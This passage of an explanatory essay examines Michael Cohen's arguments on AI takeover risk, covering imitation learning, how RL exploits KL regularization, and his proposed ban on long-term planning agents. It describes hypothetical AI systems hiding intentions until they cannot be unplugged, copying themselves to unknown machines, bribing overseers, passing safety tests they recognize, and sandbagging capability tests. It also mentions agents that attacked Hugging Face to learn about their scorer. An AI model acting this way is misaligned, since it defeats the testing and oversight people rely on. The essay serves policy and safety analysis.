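Another weakness of the basic argument is that no human has ever been able to take over the world, so history doesn't show what a person would do with that ability. It is easier to believe that hardly anyone would choose human extinction than that hardly anyone would choose to rule the world.

An imitator's safety therefore depends partly on its limited competence. Cohen explained on the Center for AI Policy podcast that an imitator might do elaborate calculations to predict an essay that a person wrote without much thought, but that the resulting essay would be about as good as the person's.

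Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI could surpass people even if it only imitates human goals and ways of thinking, because many copies can run in parallel and exchange information quickly. Ordinary human flaws would then be dangerous. This warning is hard to reconcile with the imitation paper, which Cohen also co-wrote. A million fast copies working together would be unlike anything in the training data, even if each copy behaved like a person.

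An imitator may also be too limited to replace a skilled worker. People can spend months on an unfamiliar problem and come to understand things nobody had understood before. A network that copies what experts already do may not learn in this way. Developers could add a learning process that rewards good results, but then the safety argument for imitation would no longer apply to the system. They could also try to imitate how people learn over long periods, but it is unclear whether that would work.

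### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps learning from its demonstrator while acting in a world that never restarts. Earlier theory had assumed restarts, which would be like giving a driving program a new car after every crash.

The imitator keeps many models of the demonstrator and weights them by how well they have predicted the demonstrator's actions. At each step, it gives every action the lowest probability that any of the models with the most weight gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose one of these models gives 0.7 to turning left and 0.3 to turning right, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.3 and asks the demonstrator to act with probability 0.1. If the second model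 gave zero probability to turning left, the imitator would never turn left on its own.

Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulated travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator began with about half a million models of the employee. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit in any run.

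A cutoff, α, determines how much weight a model needs to count. If the correct model starts with weight w, the probability that it always counts is at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues also prove that requests for help become rare, and they prove an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control.

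That bound is zero for an event that the demonstrator would never cause, but it is extremely weak for events that are merely unlikely. With two possible actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 1 percent only if the event's probability when the demonstrator acts has more than a million zeros after the decimal point. The proofs also require the correct model to be among the imitator's hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic.

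### How reinforcement learning exploits an imitator's doubts

Developers first train language models to imitate people by predicting human text, then use RL to make them more useful. They often add KL regularization, a penalty that grows as the new policy diverges from a trusted base policy, in this case the original imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that this safeguard can fail if the imitator is Bayesian.

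The divergence of a new policy π from a base policy β is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a))

where the sum runs over possible courses of action a. If π always takes a course to which β gives probability 1/1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If β gives it probability zero, the divergence is infinite. A perfect copy of a careful person would therefore be an excellent base policy, because no finite penalty would allow anything the person would never do.

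A Bayesian imitator can't be that certain, especially in a new situation. Suppose it gives a weight of 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that the person will follow a certain simple, reward-maximizing policy after some unprecedented event. The RL agent waits for the event and then follows that policy. Suppose the imitator's other hypotheses give each of the policy's actions a probability of only one in ten. The first action then adds about 2.3 nats to the KL divergence between the agent and the imitator. But the imitator bases each prediction on the actions so far, and every action that fits the policy raises the weight of the first hypothesis. After four actions the total is 6.8 nats, and the imitator now predicts that the policy will continue. However long the agent follows it, the total can't exceed 6.9 nats. Over a million actions, that is about 0.000007 nats per action.

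The strange hypothesis has weight because its program is only slightly longer than an ordinary one that imitates the person. It adds an instruction to find and follow a high-reward policy once event E has happened. Both programs make the same predictions until E, so no earlier data can distinguish them. If the extra instruction takes Δ bits, it reduces the weight by a factor of at most 2^Δ, and the total penalty is at most about 0.69Δ nats. Ten bits would reduce the weight by a factor of at most about 1,000. A real program would surely need more, but even 100 bits would add a penalty of at most about 69 nats over the agent's lifetime.

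More training data barely helps. It leaves fewer simple unprecedented events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen's pessimistic agents are safe because they can't rule out that something new will be a disaster. A Bayesian imitator is similarly uncertain about new situations, but the RL agent can choose which of the imitator's uncertainties to exploit.

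One LessWrong reader of the paper by Cohen and colleagues suggested that if an agent can extrapolate reward to a new situation, it can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. Another replied that reward can be extrapolated further than normal behavior. Curing malaria deserves a high reward even if it takes steps no person would think of. That is why developers want RL, but it also means the agent will often be in situations where the imitator is unsure.

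### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a version of the language model Mixtral-8x7B trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student, and an RL agent built on the same model played the teacher. After each student reply, another program scored how positive it was from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

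The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many such replies. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit more in. With 10 nats, it couldn't always get an empty reply. The agent used most of its budget early, and after that Mixtral itself predicted more silence. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the 20-nat teacher 88.7 percent of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7 percent of the time.

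Ten nats correspond to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Lengthening conversations without raising the budget lowered the divergence per token, but silence was at least as common. Developers who look only at the average divergence per token could miss the problem.

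The experiment supports the claim that RL can amplify a simple pattern that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't test whether high-reward policies are usually simple, because silence is simple whatever reward it earns. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because its agent had learned too little.

Cohen and his coauthors propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". They would use the imitator that asks for help as the base policy. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0, this imitator uses the lowest of these, 0, and KL regularization then rules the action out. As long as the correct model is among the plausible ones, the constraint is at least as strict as one based on the real demonstrator.

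However, nobody knows how to approximate this imitator with a practical amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be progress toward this, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible. The agent would also sometimes have to stop and wait for a person. They expect the agent to reach "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

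### Are current language models still imitators?

In 2024 Cohen called chatbots "a bit of a kind of unholy hybrid" of imitation and weak reinforcement learning (RL). He thought that retraining an imitator for another objective could plausibly unlock abilities that imitation leaves unused, but he wasn't sure how easily. Developers have since made RL a much larger part of training, particularly for mathematics, programming and long computer tasks, where software can often check the result.

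Reinforcement learning (RL) moves current models towards the class that Cohen considers dangerous, because more of their ability now comes from pursuing results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer acted more like people determined to pass a test than like conscientious engineers. But more RL doesn't necessarily give a model a longer horizon, because training that rewards a finished task gives it no direct reason to care about reward after the task ends. This is only partly reassuring, since a model that works on the open internet isn't confined to a sealed room, and its tasks can be long. Current models have moved too far from imitation for Cohen and Hutter's argument to cover them, but that doesn't make them long-horizon reward maximizers.

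The kind of reward also matters. Christiano favors process-based RL, in which an overseer judges each action without waiting for its consequences, and thinks it is about as risky as imitation. Cohen agreed in a sense, but he has a stricter idea of what counts as a consequence. He thinks that if the overseer discusses an action with a large group before judging it, the agent has already acted on the world, because the discussion is part of the world.

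### Who should oversee whom?

Scalable oversight is a plan to have weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, with enough levels that no system has to supervise one far more capable than itself. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy podcast that this works well if every level consists of imitators, because the result is something like an organization of people, and the resemblance grows as the imitators improve. If the levels consist of RL agents, he expects the plan to fail, because the strongest agent can bribe its overseers with maximal reward to do nothing.

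Copies of one imitator would probably share blind spots, so ten levels of them might all miss the same mistake. Current models are harder to classify, because they could behave like colleagues in familiar work and still exploit a reward when the opportunity is good enough.

Bengio and colleagues propose an overseer with no goals of its own. Their Scientist AI would combine a world-model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would explain what people say instead of imitating it. If a salesman claims that a used car has never been in an accident, an imitator learns to make such claims, whereas a Scientist AI should estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

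Bengio and colleagues want to use it to speed up science and to help build smarter AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail, by estimating how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high. A forecast can affect events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. To avoid this, designers could ask the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist.

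An open-minded Bayesian predictor is better suited to serving as a guardrail than as a base policy. The guardrail can block an unfamiliar action if the predictor can't rule out disaster. It might also block valuable new ideas, much as Cohen's pessimistic agents avoid them. A strong agent would have an incentive to look for harmful actions to which the predictor wrongly assigns a low risk. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the predictor more accurate, but they describe a research plan, which nobody had yet tested against such an agent.

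## Which systems does Cohen want prohibited, and how did he come to that view?

Cohen wants governments to ban the development of long-term planning agents (LTPAs) that are capable enough to escape human control, until somebody knows how to make them safe. He asked for something close to this in January 2023, while he was a doctoral student, and worked out the details the following year.

### The bear and the treats

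On 25 January 2023, Cohen and Michael Osborne were the first witnesses in a House of Commons inquiry into the governance of AI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), also lists two written submissions from them. The MPs' questions that morning show that Cohen and Osborne had written about the economic value of different types of AI as well as "existential risk".

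In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Cohen told the MP Tracey Crouch that superhuman AI, meaning AI better than people at pretty much any task, could kill everyone. A dog trained with treats learns to do whatever earns treats, he said, unless it finds the treat cupboard. If you tried to train a bear in the woods the same way, he added, it would probably just take the bag of treats.

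The dog and the bear get the same training, but only the bear can take over the process. The analogy leaves out the most disputed step in Cohen's argument, which is that training makes an AI system want its reward. That remains an open question, whereas a bear wants food before anyone trains it.

When Crouch took him to mean that nobody could reduce the risk, Cohen said people could, because the danger doesn't come from systems that only predict or that imitate people. Governments would need to "regulate away certain algorithms" and could leave the rest alone. Crouch asked how anyone could regulate AI without an agreed definition. Cohen answered that AI was the wrong concept and that the law should target artificial agents that plan over the long term using a learned model of the world. He thought those terms were much easier to define.

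She also asked about black boxes, models whose inner workings nobody can read. Cohen thought rules that depended on inspecting those workings were less likely to succeed. He suggested that regulators could look instead at the design of the algorithm that produced the model. This is practical because a company's training code specifies what the model is rewarded for and over what period, even if nobody understands the resulting network.

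Osborne endorsed what Cohen said, but himself advised the committee to judge AI case by case, according to its application. Under that approach, a system might be legal for sorting case reports and illegal for recognizing faces. In Cohen's view, the application hardly matters, because a sufficiently capable long-term planner would be dangerous whatever job its owners gave it.

### A button on Mars

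Several MPs were skeptical. Stephen Metcalfe asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Cohen replied that a system much smarter than people would avoid raising suspicion while people could still unplug it, and might first copy its code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and changed the subject. Aaron Bell compared the worry to the fear that CERN's particle accelerator might accidentally end the universe. Cohen said that academics had looked closer at CERN and found no reason for concern, but that these algorithms seemed more concerning as academics looked closer at them.

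Bell then asked whether regulation was realistic, since it would have to be global and some countries might ignore it. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that in fact kills everyone. If all countries understood what it did, he said, none would race to reach it.

That works if everyone is certain. Suppose a government values dominance at 1, counts extinction as a loss of 10, and thinks the button has a probability p of killing everyone. Pressing it looks worthwhile when 1 − p is greater than 10p, or when p is below about 9 percent. A government that put the risk at 5 percent would press. If it also expected a rival to press anyway, holding back would protect nobody. Cohen did make a shared understanding of the risk a condition, so the button example is better read as describing what diplomacy has to achieve than as predicting that diplomacy will succeed.

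The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted the remark about the button in its interim report, and noted that reaching such an understanding, along with the inspections it would require, would be a significant diplomatic and technical challenge. The committee put existential risk last in a list of twelve challenges. It also warned against treating AI as magic that creates sentient machines capable of improving themselves and making independent decisions.

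Cohen told Bell that there was a small chance of superhuman AI within five years, nearly four of which have now passed, and a chance that it would take another sixty. He was confident only that it wouldn't come in the next month, and thought there were "several years at least". He recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. The months before superhuman AI might look quite ordinary, so Cohen wanted governments to prepare for the early end of the range.

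### Why a passed test may prove nothing

Cohen had told Metcalfe in passing that running a system through a bunch of tests wouldn't help much to show whether it would do something catastrophic. In April 2024 this became the central point of *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a three-page article in *Science* that he wrote with the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The article argues that governance has to address the prospect of AI systems that nobody can safely test.

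They define an LTPA as an algorithm designed to make plans and to favor one plan over another if it expects the first to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy podcast that long-horizon RL agents are the central example in current research. The definition doesn't require an LTPA to be harmful. Cohen thinks that some possible LTPAs would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to make them.

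Suppose a developer wants to find out whether such an agent would escape if it could. If the developer gives it a real opportunity, a dangerous agent may take it, and the test itself causes the disaster. The developer can instead stage a fake opportunity in a sealed environment, which works if the agent is fooled. But an agent that recognizes the test can work out that only agents that pass will get into the real world, so it will behave.

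A little arithmetic makes the second problem clearer. Let p be the probability, before the test, that an agent is unsafe, and q the probability that an unsafe agent passes. If safe agents always pass, then after a pass the probability that the agent is unsafe is

pq / (pq + 1 − p)

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, a pass lowers the probability from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If q is 0.99, a pass lowers it only to just under 50 percent. Developers can't easily tell when q has jumped, because a high q looks the same from the outside as a long run of safe agents. Cohen expects that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that their tricks work on the most advanced agents of the day, and that none of these results would be evidence about agents able to see through those tricks.

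Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that people do much the same in job interviews. An agent might also behave harmlessly until a set date, by which time its developer would have deployed it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so the danger that a test itself does harm isn't just theoretical either.

The dilemma is convincing for tests of behavior, but less so for evidence that the agent can't fake, such as a proof about its design or, if anyone learns to produce one, a reliable reading of what a network is computing. It also depends on the agent having some reason to deceive its testers. An agent that cares only about its current task, and not about what happens after deployment, has no obvious reason to pass a test in order to gain freedom later.

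### What the ban would cover

The core of the proposal, as Cohen described it on the podcast, is that a legislature defines LTPAs in law, chooses proxies for how capable a system is, and prohibits anyone from developing LTPAs above a set level of capability. Cohen and colleagues add mandatory reporting and production controls, which are meant to prevent unlawful development. Prevention matters because a fine would come too late if the first serious violation produced an agent that nobody could switch off.

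For the proxies, Cohen suggested listing dangerous capabilities that would indicate an ability to escape, then estimating the resources and kind of training needed to produce an agent that had them. One crude measure of those resources is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. Systems below some threshold could be allowed because they would be too weak to threaten anyone. He did not settle on a threshold. He first mentioned ten to the twenty-something operations, then said the number might turn out to be ten to the thirty-something, depending on the next few years.

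Cohen's argument about safety tests also applies to capability tests, because an agent that can recognize a safety test might also recognize a capability test and do badly on purpose. Estimates based on computing power and training are crude, but they don't depend on the agent's cooperation, which is a good reason to accept them.

Osogami objects that compute thresholds are a poor guide to the danger of agents that get much of their ability from computation done while they run. An agent that has had modest training but searches through a great many plans might be dangerous while staying below the threshold. Cohen's wording on the podcast partly covers this case. He would prohibit running an algorithm that produces arbitrarily competent plans if it uses so much compute that nobody can rule out an escape. That rule covers running as well as training, but it is harder to enforce because a developer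 can use more computing power long after a regulator has approved the model.

Cohen would allow systems that are basically pure imitations of people, regardless of how much compute they use. He believes that however good they become at imitation, they won't use their abilities for radically superhuman ends.

Cohen thinks governments should relax the ban as science improves. If researchers found a way to verify that an advanced LTPA would decline a chance to escape, regulators could allow agents of that kind. In 2024 he thought the field didn't even have a roadmap for this, and that governments couldn't wait for one before acting.

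### SB 1047

Cohen recorded the podcast on 6 September 2024, while California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the most powerful models potentially liable for critical harms, such as a cyberattack that did half a billion dollars of damage or mass casualties from a biological weapon. Cohen defended the bill, though he said it was hardly about loss of control.

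The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against the bill, and opponents called the risks speculative. Cohen thought their opposition showed that they didn't believe this. Companies would face penalties only if their models caused serious harm or came close to it, so investors who really thought such harm impossible would have little to lose. But a company might reasonably fear the cost of compliance, or a lawsuit over harm it didn't cause, without believing that its models could help anyone build a weapon.

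He was more sympathetic to academics who worried about the bill's effect on open-source models, which anyone can download and study. He agreed that such models are useful for research. But the bill would deter developers from releasing a model only if they saw a substantial risk of critical harm from it, and he thought those models should be kept off the internet. He compared releasing them to releasing a pathogen into the population for virologists to study, when they could study it in a laboratory.

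Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. That December, Cohen gave a seminar at Oxford on how states should regulate agents that can plan better than people. According to the announcement, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *‘Regulating advanced AI systems’ with Michael Cohen* (2024), the seminar would cover whether safety tests are reliable and who, if anyone, should be permitted to build such systems.

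### The theory behind the legal line

Cohen had asked MPs for regulation more than a year before the Science article, and he continued to publish new theory after it, including the work on imitators and RL in 2025 and Golden Handcuffs in 2026. The article's legal categories come from his theory. The definition of an LTPA includes a long horizon, which gives Cohen's hypothetical agent a reason to protect its reward forever. The capability threshold corresponds to his assumption that the agent can win, and imitators are exempt because they don't plan for reward.

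Between 2023 and 2024, Cohen became willing to accept a broader prohibition. He had emphasized to the MPs that regulation could target dangerous designs and leave an enormous range of valuable AI untouched. On the podcast, he said there would "absolutely" be false positives. The definition of the systems to be prohibited also became broader, since the 2024 version no longer mentions a learned model of the world.

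Some of Cohen's own designs would be among the false positives. The Golden Handcuffs agent maximizes expected reward over a long future, so a capable enough version would seem to meet the definition of an LTPA, even though the design is meant to make such an agent safe. Boxed Myopic AI would not meet it, because it counts reward only within one episode. Cohen's theoretical work could help narrow the ban, since regulators considering relaxing it would want to see a theorem about an agent like Golden Handcuffs, along with some assurance that the system actually built satisfied the theorem's assumptions.

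### Can a regulator tell which systems are LTPAs?

It is harder to tell whether the definition covers language models trained with RL. Suppose a company trains a model on programming tasks that take a day, and gives a reward at the end if the software works. The training favors plans that lead to reward a day later, but the definition leaves unclear whether a day is a long time horizon. If the company instead rewarded the model for a business's profits over five years, there would be little doubt that the horizon was long. A regulator would have to choose a cutoff between the two, and developers would have a strong incentive to stay just below it.

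It is unclear whether Cohen's ban would cover today's leading models. He would exempt systems that are basically pure imitations, but RL now contributes too much to the leading models for that description to fit. It also isn't obvious that they are "explicitly designed to be maximally competent" at long-term goals, which is how he described the ban's target in 2024, when he still regarded chatbots as weak reinforcement learners. That description doesn't show that he wants today's models banned.

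Following Cohen's reply to Crouch about black boxes, a regulator could start by asking what the developer rewarded, over what period, and how much of the computing power went into RL. This approach also helps answer an objection from a LessWrong reader of Bengio and colleagues, who pointed out that any language model can be described as merely predicting the next token, so the label "predictor" is little help in deciding whether a system is an agent. A rule about design wouldn't depend on the label. A model trained only to match human text and a model trained to earn rewards both output probabilities for the next token, but they have different training objectives, which a regulator can check.

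The same reader's second worry is harder to answer. A powerful enough predictor might form hypotheses about itself, and mistakes in its world-model could give rise to something equivalent to persistent goals. A rule based only on design would permit such a system. Cohen and Hutter have argued that this is unlikely in imitators, and the case for exempting imitators depends on that argument.

### False positives, enforcement and speculation

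Asked how to reduce the collateral damage, Cohen said that research could draw a tighter boundary between agents that would take an opportunity to escape and agents that wouldn't. He wasn't optimistic that the boundary could be made very tight, and he thought it was too dangerous to wait. Whether a ban now is worthwhile depends on how likely a takeover is and how much people would lose under the ban. They would probably lose more today than when he spoke, because developers have come to rely on RL for much of what makes their models useful.

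He proposed treaties under which other countries would adopt similar rules and verify compliance. Where diplomacy looked unlikely to work, he favored restricting the hardware needed to build LTPAs. He also mentioned export controls and mandatory transparency about companies' safety tests as smaller steps. He conceded that a law strong enough to solve the problem might not be politically feasible yet, and that academics might need to examine the idea more carefully first.

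Verification would be difficult because the chips that train an imitator can also train an LTPA, whereas inspectors could see a rocket leaving for the button on Mars. By counting chips, inspectors could learn how much a country could build, but not which kind of system it is building. For that, they would need access to training code or some other record of what the chips did. Mandatory reporting would provide this information domestically, and a treaty would have to get rival governments to accept something similar.

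The complaint that all this is speculation irritates Cohen most. He said on the podcast that academics have two acceptable ways of avoiding the subject. They can say that they don't speculate, or they can say that they worry more about some other problem and explain why it is worrying without explaining why this one isn't. The committee's interim report has a good example of the second, a quote from Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, who warned that a focus on human-level AI leaves no room to discuss any other outcome. Her warning might be a reason to talk about human-level AI less, but it has no bearing on whether Cohen is right.

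Cohen went further and said that these two make up the vast majority of academic responses other than agreement. That may be true of the conversations he has had, but Turner's argument that trained networks needn't pursue reward is a third response, which challenges a premise of Cohen's case. If Turner is right about the systems that companies actually build, an LTPA ban would prohibit many systems that would not have seized control.

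### Limiting how well a model predicts

In late November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to move past each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring this by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text:

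perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more RL.

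A perplexity limit and Cohen's rule would prohibit nearly opposite things, though Cohen does not make this comparison here. Suppose one lab builds an extremely good predictor of human text and does nothing else to it, while a second lab takes a predictor just inside the perplexity limit and trains it with RL to pursue goals over several years. The perplexity limit would stop only the first lab. Cohen's rule would allow the first lab to continue, because he treats pure prediction as safe, and would stop the second once its agent was capable enough. If Kaplan is right about the incentive, limiting perplexity alone would push labs toward the systems Cohen most wants to prevent.

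The limit would still do some good by Cohen's standards, because a weaker predictor is a weaker starting point for an RL agent. A law that applied only to long-term planners could use the limit, alongside compute, as another proxy for capability. The larger disagreement would be over what counts as an adequate safeguard. Cohen's objection to testing would fully apply if a lab could exceed a limit by showing that its agent had passed a set of behavioral tests.
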